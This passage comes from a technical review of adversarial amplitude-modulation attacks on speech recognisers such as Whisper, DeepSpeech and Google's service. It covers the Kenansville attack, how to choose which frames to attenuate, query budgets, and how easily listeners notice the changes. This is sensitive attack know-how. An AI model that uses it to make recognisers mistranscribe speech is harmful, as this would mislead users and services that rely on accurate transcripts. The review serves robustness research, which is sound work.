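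Ramps inside the dip make it even shallower. Abrupt edges scatter energy across the spectrum, so a faint band can gain energy in a frame whose total energy has fallen.

### Models that take the raw waveform

The first layer of a raw-waveform model such as wav2vec 2.0 computes weighted sums of the samples with learned weights, so halving their amplitude halves the output. Because this layer takes no logarithm, extra attenuation soon has little further effect. A 20 dB cut removes 90% of the output, 40 dB removes 99% and 60 dB removes 99.9%. A log-mel feature, by contrast, falls as much from 40 to 60 dB of attenuation as from 20 to 40, unless it reaches the floor first.

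The effect of the smaller output on later layers depends on how the model normalises it. If a layer rescales each filter's output over the whole recording, it cancels a uniform change in level but keeps a local dip, much like subtracting the average in a log-mel system. If it rescales all the filters together at each moment, it can also cancel most of the dip, but a disturbance remains at the edges, where the gain changes within the short stretch of audio that the filters cover. Two raw-waveform models could therefore respond quite differently to the same envelope.

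### Noise inside the dip

When an attacker edits the file, the gain lowers any room noise along with the speech, so the ratio of speech to noise stays the same. All the bands fall by the same amount, as in the derivation above.

Noise that enters later, for instance when a loudspeaker plays the edited file in a room, fills the dip. Let S be the energy of the speech and N the energy of the later noise. The drop that reaches the recogniser is then

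10 log₁₀( (S + N)/(a²S + N) )

When the noise is 20 dB below the speech, cutting the speech by 10 dB lowers the total level by 9.6 dB. Cutting it by 20 dB lowers the total by 17 dB, and removing it entirely lowers the total by only 20 dB. The noise sets this limit separately in each frequency band. Where the noise was already louder than the speech, the level barely changes, so the spectrum inside the dip takes on the shape of the noise.

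Echo has a similar effect. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), which tests recognisers on recordings with masked words, warns that reverberation can carry some of a masked word's sound beyond the masked interval. Its middle group of rooms had a median reverberation time of 0.52 seconds. Reverberation time is how long an echo takes to fade by 60 dB, so in such a room an echo fades by only about 3 dB in 25 milliseconds. If a loudspeaker played a vowel with a 25-millisecond gap there, the vowel's echo would fill much of the gap, unless the microphone was close enough for the direct sound to dominate.

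### The Kenansville study

*Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”*, by Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that quiet parts of speech affect what recognisers transcribe. They suspected that recognisers depend on components of speech that people don't need, and tested this by removing the weakest ones. In one of their results, a recogniser transcribed “no evil” as “Kenansville”.

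The method splits a recording, or a short piece of it, into components, deletes every component whose strength falls below a threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. One version uses the steady tones of a Fourier transform as components. The other uses components from singular spectrum analysis (SSA). These are patterns derived from the recording itself, and each may contain several frequencies.

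To find the threshold, the program sends the rebuilt sound to the recogniser. If the transcript is still right, the program raises the threshold and removes more. If the transcript is wrong, it lowers the threshold to restore some quality. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so the search takes few queries, and Abdullah and colleagues allowed at most 15. The search doesn't require any knowledge of the recogniser's parameters.

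The tests covered two versions of Google's speech service (one for clean audio and one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, two open-source implementations of DeepSpeech, and CMU Sphinx, an older recogniser that relies mainly on statistical methods other than deep learning. A seventh system, Microsoft's Azure, identified speakers. All seven date from around 2019 or earlier.

The main test used single-word recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. Each recogniser transcribed fewer words correctly as the distortion grew. With SSA, every system's accuracy fell to 50% or less before the mean squared change per sample reached 0.01, a level at which the researchers themselves heard no loss of quality. They report that, with more distortion, the attacks succeeded on at least 85% of words while the audio stayed intelligible. Google's phone model stayed accurate at higher distortion than its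 standard model, probably because Google had trained it on noisy calls.

Isolated words are easier targets than the same words in running speech because the decoder has no surrounding sentence to use as context. For most of the word tests, the limit of intelligibility was the average distortion of GSM, a phone codec, and not a judgement by listeners. Mean squared error depends on how loud the original recording is, so it can't be converted to a signal-to-noise ratio unless the loudness is known.

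**Single phonemes.** A phoneme is one of the separate sounds of a language, such as the "t" in "temper". Abdullah and colleagues took 240 sentence recordings from 24 speakers and altered 7,600 phonemes, one at a time. With the Fourier version, vowels were the most vulnerable, as they needed the lowest thresholds. The researchers suggest that recognisers rely too heavily on the regular pattern of strong frequencies in vowels. With SSA, no class of sound was notably more vulnerable than the others, perhaps because removing an SSA component doesn't cleanly remove any one frequency.

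In a separate test, deleting half the components in a single phoneme, which lasted 31 milliseconds on average, often changed how other words in the sentence were transcribed. Google's standard model turned "the emperor had a mean temper" into "syempre Hanuman Temple" when only the first sound of "temper" was altered. Some of the wrong words come before that sound, so the error can't have spread only forward through the sentence.

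They measured the spread by cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two transcripts and gives 1 for identical counts. The average was 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 for the first DeepSpeech, 0.7 for the second and 0.78 for Google's standard model. From this they estimated that one altered phoneme spoils the next seven words in Wit and two of the next ten in Google's model. The ranking is useful, but the estimates of spoiled words are rough because cosine similarity ignores word order and doesn't count errors as word error rate does.

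**Speaker identification.** Azure was trained to recognise ten men and ten women, using seven sentences from each. The attacks altered one phoneme in the remaining three sentences. Vowels were again the most effective targets. SSA succeeded more often than the Fourier version but needed stronger changes for most phonemes. An attacker would need to alter an estimated one phoneme in about every 33, or one about every eight words, for a high chance of success.

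Abdullah and colleagues also estimated how often audio altered to fool one recogniser would fool another. Words altered to fool Google's phone model had an estimated 78% chance of fooling Google's standard model, 87% for the first DeepSpeech and 42% for Sphinx. Words altered to fool DeepSpeech had an estimated 3% chance of fooling the phone model. They counted an altered word as transferable if it was at least as distorted as the average successful attack on the other system, whether or not that system would have got it wrong. The percentages are therefore evidence that some recognisers need more distortion than others, which is a weaker finding than a count of wrong transcripts.

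To test whether the effect survives a phone call, the researchers sent successful attack recordings over the internet and AT&T's mobile network to an iPhone 6, and ran the received audio through the recognisers. Many recordings still produced errors, and the Fourier version generally survived better than the SSA version. A phone connection also compresses and drops parts of ordinary speech, so the network may have caused some of the errors.

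**Listeners.** Sixty-one people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk heard a one-minute conversation over the phone and typed out what they heard. Nobody told them that some passages had been altered. Average accuracy was 98% for the untouched passages and 90% for the altered ones. (The breakdown by speaker, 56 of 61 correct for the man's voice and all 61 for the woman's, would give a slightly higher average than 90%.)

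The difference had a p-value of 0.024, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 2.4% of the time if the alteration had no effect. Abdullah and colleagues had chosen a significance level of 0.01 in advance, so they reported no significant difference, though it would have been significant at the more common level of 0.05. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and an eight-point drop in accuracy hardly supports their conclusion that the changes create "no obstacle" to comprehension. The listeners typed words and never compared the altered sound with the original, so the study measured intelligibility and can't show that the change was inaudible.

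### What carries over to gain changes

The Kenansville attack completely removes the components selected by its threshold. Raising the threshold removes more components but doesn't attenuate any of them further, so it is not an attenuation depth, although it is easy to mistake for one.

Deleting spectral components also affects the features in almost the opposite way to a gain change. Removing components that hold 1% of a frame's energy lowers its overall level by only 0.04 dB but may push the valleys of its log-mel spectrum down by tens of decibels. Turning down the whole frame changes its loudness but keeps its spectral shape. Vowels may well be vulnerable in the Fourier test because the deletions damage their spectral shape, so that result is no reason to expect vowels to be the best place for a dip in gain.

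The finding that a small amount of energy can make a large difference to a recogniser does carry over, as one would expect from logarithmic features. The single-phoneme result also shows that altering about 30 milliseconds of sound can disrupt the transcription of a whole sentence. The search method would work on attenuation depth with little change. Searching the whole numbers of decibels from 1 to 63 by repeated halving takes six queries.

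Later tests make the original results look less impressive. *DistriBlock* (2023) describes a way to set the threshold from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which makes results easier to compare, and uses settings of 10, 15 and 25. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that the Fourier version of the attack caused no significant rise in word error rate on newer models at SNRs above 20 dB, where the deleted components hold less than 1% of the energy. At lower SNRs the errors increased, but people could easily hear the change. This test used clean recordings of read speech, whereas the published Kenansville samples started from poorer audio, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise.

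In a cruder experiment that comes closer to amplitude modulation, Abdullah and colleagues deleted random frames from 100 single-word recordings and sent the results to Google's service. They don't say whether they left silence in place of the frames or closed the gaps. Each cell gives the share of recordings that Google transcribed wrongly, followed by the PESQ score, where 1 is bad and 5 is high quality.

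| Frame length | 20% of frames deleted | 25% deleted | 30% deleted | 35% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 26%, 2.6 | 33%, 2.3 | 34%, 2.3 | 55%, 1.9 |
| 25 ms | 26%, 2.5 | 39%, 2.2 | 48%, 2.0 | 58%, 1.9 |
| 30 ms | 30%, 2.4 | 43%, 2.0 | 52%, 2.0 | 67%, 1.7 |
| 35 ms | 33%, 2.2 | 49%, 2.0 | 57%, 1.9 | 71%, 1.7 |

Errors rise steadily and quality falls as more frames are deleted. The total amount deleted matters more than the length of each deleted piece, at least over the range tested. Every frame was either left intact or removed entirely, so the experiment tested only one attenuation depth.

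### Tremolo and gain in a robustness benchmark

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applies 114 kinds and strengths of disturbance to recorded speech, including a tremolo of 20 cycles per second at four modulation depths. The tremolo was made with SoX, an audio program in which a depth of 50% means the gain swings between 1 and 0.5, and 100% means it swings between 1 and 0. The gain never rises above 1, so the effect can't cause clipping.

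A cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, twice as long as a Whisper frame. The frame nearest the trough, where the gain is lowest, therefore includes some of the louder speech on either side. The table compares the lowest gain with the fall in energy, relative to unaltered speech, in a frame centred on the trough (calculated for a steady sound). It also lists the benchmark's scores for lost quality.

| Tremolo depth | Lowest gain | Fall in frame energy | Quality loss, PESQ | Quality loss, DNSMOS |
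|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −6.0 dB | 5.6 dB | 9.9 | 23.1 |
| 66% | −9.4 dB | 8.6 dB | 17.8 | 37.2 |
| 83% | −15.4 dB | 13.4 dB | 37.1 | 72.1 |
| 100% | silence | 22.5 dB | 75.5 | 111.4 |

DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. Shah and colleagues rescaled both scores so that the average across all their disturbances is 50 and a higher number means a greater loss of quality. On both scores, each step in tremolo depth lowers quality more than the one before, although the steps are almost equal in size.

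The benchmark's tables average errors over eleven special effects, including pitch shifts, speed changes and an echo-like chorus, and over all four strengths, so they don't give word error at each tremolo depth. The scores are the rise in word error rate divided by the loss of quality, which gives less weight to errors on badly degraded speech. For English, where lower is better, Whisper large-v2 scored 2.8, NVIDIA's Parakeet RNN-T 6.4, its Canary model 15.0 and the large wav2vec 2.0 model 24.1. Whisper copes well with special effects as a group, but its performance on tremolo alone can't be worked out from this score.

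The benchmark's gain test is little help in understanding attenuation because it multiplies the amplitude of recordings by 10 to 40 (20 to 32 dB). This probably clips them heavily, which changes the spectrum in ways that turning speech down doesn't.

Moreover, the benchmark's tremolo has a fixed rate and arbitrary timing, neither chosen to cause errors. Shah and colleagues found that the models that coped best with ordinary disturbances were only mediocre against search-optimised noise. The large wav2vec 2.0 model did badly on special effects, but optimised noise raised its word error rate by only 31.1 percentage points, compared with 53.6 for Whisper large-v2. A recogniser that copes well with tremolo could still be vulnerable to an envelope chosen to cause errors.

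Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared the effects of random and optimised added noise on Whisper. The large model's word error rate was 1.6% on clean speech and 32.6% when random noise was as loud as the speech. Optimised noise with about 1/3,000 of the speech's energy (an SNR of 35 dB) raised it to 45.3%.

An attacker who changes only the gain will generally need a much larger change, as measured by SNR, than one who adds noise to have a comparable chance of success. If the altered frames hold a tenth of the recording's energy, an SNR of 35 dB allows an attenuation of only 0.5 dB, which moves Whisper's features by about 0.013. A plain gain envelope also moves all 80 bands in a frame together, while added noise can push each band up or down independently.

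### Does error rise steadily or jump?

No published study appears to have varied frame selection and attenuation depth together on a current recogniser, or to have plotted word error against depth alone. The shape of that error curve therefore has to be inferred from the mechanism and related experiments.

For a single recording, the word error rate can only move in jumps as the attenuation deepens. The features change smoothly, but the decoder switches words only when one becomes more probable than another. The transcript of "turn off the kitchen light" might stay correct as the attacker deepens a dip from 1 to 8 dB, then change "off" to "of" at 9 dB. In a five-word sentence, each such error adds 20 percentage points to the word error rate.

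Averaging over many recordings smooths out the jumps, because each recording's transcript changes at a different depth. Abdullah and colleagues found this pattern in a test of 1,000 words. Each word was transcribed either correctly or incorrectly, but the share of correct transcripts fell progressively as the distortion increased. An average curve for attenuation depth would probably also start almost flat, since the loudness of normal speech varies by several decibels from moment to moment and recognisers have learned to handle that variation.

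Errors on a single recording don't necessarily keep rising as the attenuation deepens. A dip of 15 dB might resemble a consonant, while complete silence in the same place might resemble a pause and leave the words intact. A search that halves the range of depths at each step is reliable only if errors keep rising with depth, so it can miss a shallower dip that would have misled the recogniser.

The calculations above suggest that the average should level off at large attenuation depths. For a 25-millisecond dip, overlapping frames can keep the change in Whisper's input below 19 dB, and noise that enters later can impose a similar limit. Deepening such a dip from 20 dB to 40 dB would then gain the attacker very little. But in clean files, the log-mel features of longer dips can keep falling until they reach the floor.

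## Choosing which frames to change

An attacker has to decide where to put each dip in amplitude as well as how deep to make it. A 20 dB dip in the pause between two words removes little but room noise, while the same dip on the "f" of "off" may remove most of what distinguishes the word from "all".

### Why position matters

Most of the energy in speech is in the vowels, which are long and loud. Consonants such as "f", "t" and "k" are short and weak, so silencing one barely lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Yet a single consonant can be the only difference between two words, as in "light" and "night".

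Loudness also helps mark where words begin and end, so a dip in the wrong place could turn "a nice" into "an ice". That counts as two word substitutions, although every speech sound is still there.

Quiet speech may not reach the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on whispered recordings and found that some lost many words. Several of those systems decide on the server when speech or a speaker's turn has ended, so the words could disappear at that stage. One service's share of missing words fell from 27.6% to 21.2% when it waited for 5 seconds of silence, instead of 0.6 seconds, before ending a segment. A long, deep dip in amplitude could presumably cause the same kind of loss, although whispering changes much more than loudness.

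Context makes a recogniser harder to mislead. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper often uses the preceding words to choose the next ones. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn partly by predicting hidden stretches of speech, a task that *Is Self-Supervised Learning Enough to Fill in the Gap?* (2024) likens to filling gaps in damaged audio.

Neighbouring sounds help too. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) looked at words ending in "nt" or "nd" whose speakers had dropped the last consonant. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal descriptions of the remaining "n", then tested it on fully pronounced words. At best it told "t" from "d" about 95% of the time with a small Whisper model and 93.5% with wav2vec 2.0. The "n" evidently carries traces of the consonant that should follow it, so silencing a final "t" may not be enough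 to hide it. (The test examined internal descriptions, not transcripts.)

Whole words are harder to restore. In *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* (2020), a recogniser that also received a matching picture recovered 40.6% of the masked words at the 20% masking level and 31.3% at the 60% level. With a mismatched picture, the figures were 29.3% and 20.2%.

Some lost words are easier to recover from context than others. In "Turn off the kitchen light", "light" is easy to guess from the other words, but "off" is not, because "on" would also fit. Dips should therefore do the most damage where the sound is the only evidence for a word.

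### Two selections with the same energy

In an invented example, the kitchen-light recording has a total energy of 1,200 units, and an attacker tries silencing two different selections of 25-millisecond frames.

| Frames silenced (invented) | Energy removed | SNR | Transcript | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame in the middle of the vowel of "light" | 12 units | 20 dB | turn off the kitchen light | 0% |
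| Four frames of "f" in "off" and two of "l" in "light" | 12 units | 20 dB | turn all the kitchen night | 40% |

The vowel can still be recognised because plenty of it remains on either side of the gap. The "l" is lost, and the "n" at the end of "kitchen" makes "night" a natural mistake.

The comparison changes if both selections have the same number of frames. Silencing six vowel frames of that loudness would remove 72 units and lower the SNR to 12.2 dB. Whether one selection rule beats another therefore depends on what the experimenter held equal.

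### What each rule needs

The table compares five ways of choosing frames. The query counts are for a four-second recording and cover only the choice of frames, not any later search for the best depth.

| Rule | What the attacker needs | Queries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The recording | None | Many dips fall in pauses or on sounds that context can restore |
| Energy | The recording | None | A faint consonant and background noise can look alike |
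| Speech sound | The recording, its transcript and an alignment program | None | Recognisers may depend on different sounds |
| Gradient | The model's parameters, or at least its output scores | None with the parameters, about 160 without them for 25-millisecond frames | It predicts the effect of a small change, not of a deep cut |
| Measured importance | The recogniser's transcripts | About 120 for the overlapping frames that Wu and Rajan used | Testing one frame at a time misses frames that matter only in combination |

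A rule based on energy can select either the loudest or the quietest frames. The loudest are mostly vowels, and removing them lowers the SNR a lot, while the quietest are mostly pauses, which are pointless to remove. A sensible rule would exclude the pauses and then take the quietest frames that remain. *MAM* (2020) shows that pauses can be found without a transcript. Its program finds silent areas by smoothing the signal and comparing it with a threshold, though it does this to choose which stretches of speech to hide during training.

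To select frames by speech sound, an attacker can use forced alignment, in which a program uses a recording and its transcript to work out when the speaker said each word or sound. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) used it to silence chosen words. People who want to protect their own speech from transcription already know the words, and others could start from a recogniser's transcript. It is less clear which sounds to choose. Vowels were the most vulnerable in one version of the Kenansville attack, but that attack deleted parts of the spectrum instead of turning down whole frames.

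Gradients are a more specific guide to which frames to change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, examined how strongly each sample of a two-second recording affected DeepSpeech's loss. Only 5% of the samples had gradients of at least 80% of the maximum, and most had gradients close to zero.

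An attacker without the model's parameters has to find those samples by querying the model, and testing every sample of a three-second recording once takes 48,000 queries. Wang and colleagues instead split the samples into groups, tested a few from each and kept dividing the promising groups. After 50,000 queries, their attack had succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 71% when it chose samples at random. The gain was modest, considering how few samples had large gradients. The search also used the model's output scores, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

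The result applies to added noise. A gain change has far fewer unknowns, since three seconds of speech contain only 120 frames of 25 milliseconds. But each sample's gradient counts in proportion to the sample's value, so a large gradient matters little where the waveform is near zero. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out, so a frame with a few influential samples is not necessarily influential itself.

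### Measuring importance by silencing

Wu and Rajan silenced each frame in turn and classed it as important if the word error rate (WER) between the transcripts before and after silencing was above zero.

Their frames had 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second, about five times the usual 25 milliseconds. A new frame began every 32 milliseconds, so most instants fell into four frames. A gap of 128 milliseconds can remove a consonant and part of the next vowel, or all of a quickly spoken "the", so the test is better at locating important syllables than important instants. It also treats a frame that changes one word the same as one that changes five, although an attacker could set a stricter threshold.

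They compared three selection rules. "Important" altered only the frames that passed the test, "Random" altered the same number of frames, chosen at random, and "All" altered every frame.

The alteration itself was not silence. It relied on frequency masking, the effect by which a loud tone hides quieter tones close to it in frequency. For each frame, a model of hearing estimates the level below which a component is inaudible. Wu and Rajan then changed only the hidden components, in one of three ways:

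- Griffin-Lim raises them to the threshold of audibility and estimates new phases for the sound.
- Original Phase raises them in the same way but keeps the recording's own phases.
- Deletion removes them and also keeps the original phases.

The tests used 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, which contains audiobook readings, and 200 from Common Voice, which contains sentences read by volunteers. The recognisers were DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's speech service. These are the Common Voice results for the two methods that kept the original phases. PESQ is a computed score, with a maximum of 4.5 here, and is only a rough substitute for listeners.

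| Method and frames | PESQ | WER, DeepSpeech | WER, Sphinx | WER, Google | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, important frames | 4.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 154 |
| Deletion, all frames | 3.13 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| Original Phase, important frames | 3.93 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 155 |
| Original Phase, all frames | 3.22 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 3.5 |

With Deletion, altering only the important frames kept between 80% and 95% of the WER caused by altering every frame, and raised PESQ by more than a point. But it took 154 seconds, nearly all of which was spent finding the frames, while altering every frame took 2.5 seconds and required no queries. Griffin-Lim caused the most errors, but its median PESQ tended to fall below 3, the researchers' cut-off for good quality. They attribute this to the estimated phases.

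Wu and Rajan also ran the Kenansville attack on the same recordings. It scored 3.12 on PESQ, with WERs of 0.39, 0.44 and 0.14. Deletion on important frames matched Kenansville on DeepSpeech, did slightly worse on Sphinx and much better on Google, and its PESQ was far higher.

Comparing important frames with random ones is the best test of whether position matters, but the result is less clear-cut. In most combinations of recogniser, dataset and method, altering random frames gave the lowest WER but also the highest PESQ, with important frames in between. Some random frames probably fell in pauses, where a change affects neither the words nor the quality score. The paper describes significant differences between altering all the frames and altering a subset, but not between altering important and random frames.

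### The Pareto front

A Pareto front is a way to compare attacks when one causes more errors and another sounds better. An attack is on the front if no other attack beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Suppose attack A has a WER of 0.4 and a PESQ of 4.0. Attack B, with a WER of 0.3 and a PESQ of 3.8, is worse on both measures, so it is not on the front. Attack C, with a WER of 0.6 and a PESQ of 3.2, is on the front because it causes more errors than A, even though it sounds worse.

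For Original Phase on Common Voice and DeepSpeech, Wu and Rajan found that 25 attacks on the front altered important frames, 15 altered random frames and only one altered all frames. They report the same trend for the other combinations. They also compared the three methods separately on important frames, where Deletion had 28 attacks on the front, Original Phase had 10 and Griffin-Lim had one.

The measured positions were better than random ones, but 15 is a good score for a rule that ignores the content of the recording. The counts also appear to pool attacks on different recordings. Attacks on one unusually easy recording can then displace attacks on harder recordings from the front, so the counts describe the best cases and are weak evidence about a typical recording.

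All of this is indirect evidence for amplitude modulation. The search silences whole frames, and the final attack alters the faint parts of their spectrum. Neither step turns a frame down by, say, 10 dB. Even if silencing a frame changes a word, turning it down partway may not. Silencing several important frames together may also do more or less damage than expected from testing each one separately.

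### Do recognisers depend on the same frames?

An attacker who can't query the target could use another recogniser to look for important frames. This works only if the two systems depend on the same parts of the recording. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested whether different recognisers do so on 100 Common Voice recordings in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

They used frames of 512 samples (32 milliseconds) and silenced random groups of them to make 100 variants of each recording. One of their methods counts how often the transcript changed when a given frame was silent and when it was intact, then ranks the frames by those counts. The program then restores frames to an otherwise silent recording, starting from the top of the ranking, until the transcript is acceptable. Because this method silences frames in groups, it can detect some of the combinations that single-frame tests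 miss, and the number of queries for the ranking doesn't grow with the length of the recording.

The recognisers needed 56% of the frames on average to produce a transcript with a similar meaning. With a second method, and a rule that the wording could not change, they needed 92%. If exact wording depends on almost the whole recording, the important frames in the earlier study may have covered much of the speech.

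For the first method, Google's set of frames agreed with Sphinx's by 81% and with DeepSpeech's by 67%. Two sets that each contained a random 56% of the frames would overlap by 56%, so frames found on one recogniser are a fairly weak guide to another, at least for Google and DeepSpeech.

### Fewer positions, larger changes

An attacker who alters less of a recording usually has to alter it more strongly. Liu, Wan and Ding (2019), in *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, measured this trade-off for added noise on DeepSpeech. They chose a fixed share of the samples at random and let a white-box search change only those, with the aim of producing a chosen sentence. In their best-performing version, the results were:

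| Share of samples altered | Success rate | Peak of the noise relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | −27.4 dB |
| 15% | 100% | −36.0 dB |
| 30% | 100% | −42.5 dB |

Cutting the share from 30% to 5% made the noise 15 dB louder, and the attack still failed a quarter of the time. A gain attack probably faces a similar trade-off with a harder limit, because an attacker can't turn a frame down any further once it is silent.

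The method applies its weighting near the end of the search, when the transcript is one character away from the target, as with "warld" for "world". The program then finds the stretch of audio that produced the wrong character and gives changes there more weight. The same idea could suit a gain envelope, with the search concentrating on words the recogniser still gets right. But the experiments vary the share of samples and the measure of similarity, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

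Liu and colleagues also hid a command in the quiet stretch before a sentence. In 85% of cases, DeepSpeech transcribed the command followed by the original words. This would be hard to do with a gain envelope, because a quiet stretch contains almost nothing to scale.

### Inserting silence

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, inserted silence into recordings while computing adversarial noise. They divided about four seconds of audio into roughly 500 frames of 8 milliseconds, which gave 501 possible positions, and picked 10 at random. They report that the silence separated sounds from their context, raised the success rate and sounded at worst like minor pauses.

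The size of the effect is unclear because the study's table of success rates covers added noise and two other techniques but not silence. Inserting silence keeps all the original speech but delays everything after the gap, whereas attenuation keeps the timing but removes some of the speech. The study supports the idea that short silences can disrupt recognition, but not any particular rule for placing dips.

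### Random gaps in newer systems

The recognisers in the Wu and Rajan study were available by 2021, and larger models since then cope much better with gaps. Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network*, simulated a poor internet connection by replacing random frames of the mel spectrum with zeros, in runs of varying length. Whisper computes one of these frames every 10 milliseconds. They tested the base version of Whisper, with 74 million parameters, and large-v2, with 1.55 billion, on four languages. Large-v2 coped best with Spanish and worst with French. The table gives word error rates.

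| Share of frames lost | Base, Spanish | Base, French | Large-v2, Spanish | Large-v2, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3% | 24.7% | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 33.8% | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 24.7% | 48.6% | 4.2% | 10.3% |
| 30% | 38.3% | 69.5% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 126.7% | 12.7% | 48.3% |

The base model got worse as soon as frames were removed. With a fifth of the frames removed, large-v2 lost only half a percentage point in Spanish and about three points in French. Choosing frames at random is nearly useless against the larger model unless the attacker removes a great deal of speech. The random deletions in the Kenansville study did far more harm, but only to isolated words.

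Deliberately chosen gaps could do more damage than random ones. Random losses mostly remove parts of words and leave the rest intact. If the same proportion of frames, 20%, covered whole words instead, roughly one word in five would be lost. Even if the recogniser guessed half of those correctly, the WER would rise by about 10 percentage points. Listeners would lose those words too, so an attacker who wants people to follow the speech needs a pattern between random gaps and whole-word gaps.

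Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (*AnchorPrompt*, 2026) tested how random gaps affect audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. They silenced random 100-millisecond pieces of each recording until 40% or 60% of it was silent, then asked multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. Across three models and three sets of questions, accuracy fell by 2.8 to 17.2 percentage points, averaged over the two amounts of silence. Between 12% and 37% of the answers differed from those for the intact recording.

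Losing half of the audio did surprisingly little harm on multiple-choice questions, but these require less of the audio than transcription does. A model can often identify an animal or a language from what remains, whereas it must recognise every word to produce a correct transcript.

The models often gave an answer even when the whole recording was silent. Audio Flamingo 3 chose an option every time, Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 36% to 73% of the questions, depending on the set, and Qwen3-Omni for 17% to 39%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a similar problem in speech recognition, where Whisper tends to write plausible sentences over silence. A long silenced stretch could therefore add words to a transcript as well as remove them. The added words would raise the WER, but they would be a problem if the goal were an empty transcript.

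## When listeners hear the change

Whether people notice an altered recording can mean four things. If someone has put a dip at the end of "off" in the kitchen-light sentence, listeners may be able to tell the altered version from the original when they hear the two side by side. Listeners who hear only the altered version have to judge whether it sounds odd, and they might blame the dip on a poor connection. They may also find the sound unpleasant or fail to understand the words.

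Results for the same recordings can differ widely depending on what listeners are asked to do. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested 25 colleagues and friends on speech with added adversarial noise, shaped using a model of hearing to make it hard to hear. The listeners transcribed the words perfectly. But when they heard recordings one at a time, they judged only 36% of the altered ones clean, compared with 82% of the originals. When they heard an original and its altered version as a pair, they picked out the original 80% of the time.

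Listeners can also notice a change without minding it. According to *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, people noticed boosts of about 4 dB in the low and middle frequencies of short sentences and 7 dB in the high frequencies. They consistently preferred one version only when boosts reached 5 to 9 dB or cuts reached 4 to 12 dB.

### The smallest noticeable change in level

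Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, played the same short sentence twice over headphones, sometimes with extra gain on one of the two, and asked 41 listeners whether the two sounded the same. When the gain applied to all frequencies, the typical listener needed 2.0 dB to notice the change in speech and 1.5 dB in steady noise with the same average spectrum. When it applied only to a single octave around 1,000 Hz, the thresholds were 6.7 dB for speech and 2.4 dB for noise. All the listeners had some hearing loss and their median age was 69, although the degree of loss didn't predict how well they heard gain applied to all frequencies.

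The extra gain in that study lasted for the whole sentence. Espinoza-Varas, Hilton and Guo (2018) came closer to an amplitude-modulation perturbation in *Object-based attention modulates the discrimination of level increments in stop-consonant noise bursts*. They multiplied the samples of one consonant by a constant and left the rest of the word unchanged. Listeners heard the word twice and said which version had the louder consonant. The table gives the increase in level they needed to answer correctly 75% of the time.

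| Consonant made louder | Heard alone | Heard in the word |
|---|---|---|
| "p" of "pack" | 1.8 dB | 3.2 dB |
| "k" of "pack" | 1.9 dB | 2.5 dB |
| "p" of "pat" | 2.7 dB | 9.7 dB |
| "t" of "pat" | 2.0 dB | 2.4 dB |

The vowel after the "p" makes the change harder to hear. A loud sound can hide a quieter one that comes shortly after it (forward masking) or, over a much shorter time, just before it (backward masking). It can also make the quieter sound's loudness harder to judge, even when that sound remains perfectly audible. Espinoza-Varas and colleagues cite experiments with brief tones of about 60 dB, in which a 90 dB sound a tenth of a second away raised the smallest noticeable difference by as much as 20 dB. They attribute this to listeners grouping the two sounds together. An opening "p" runs straight into its vowel, while the final consonants in their recordings followed about 190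 milliseconds of silence, which would make them easier to hear separately. The "p" of "pat" was also unusually faint.

Unlike ordinary listeners, these listeners knew which consonant to attend to and had practised the task. Most needed 200 to 300 practice trials before they could do it well. In a second experiment the word changed from trial to trial, and the threshold for the opening consonant ranged from 4.8 to 10.0 dB.

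Both studies made speech louder, whereas most of these attacks make it quieter. For changes of a few decibels, the detection thresholds are probably similar in both directions. A 30 dB cut is different because the listener may hear a missing consonant instead of a quiet one.

### Periodic modulation and short gaps

Psychologists have mostly used steady sounds to measure how well people detect fluctuating gain. Viemeister (1979), in *Temporal modulation transfer functions based upon modulation thresholds*, applied a periodic envelope to noise covering a wide range of frequencies and found the smallest modulation depth that people could detect at each rate. The noise matters because modulating a tone adds sidebands, which a listener might hear as extra tones. Noise already contains every frequency in its range, so listeners can detect the modulation only by hearing the fluctuation.

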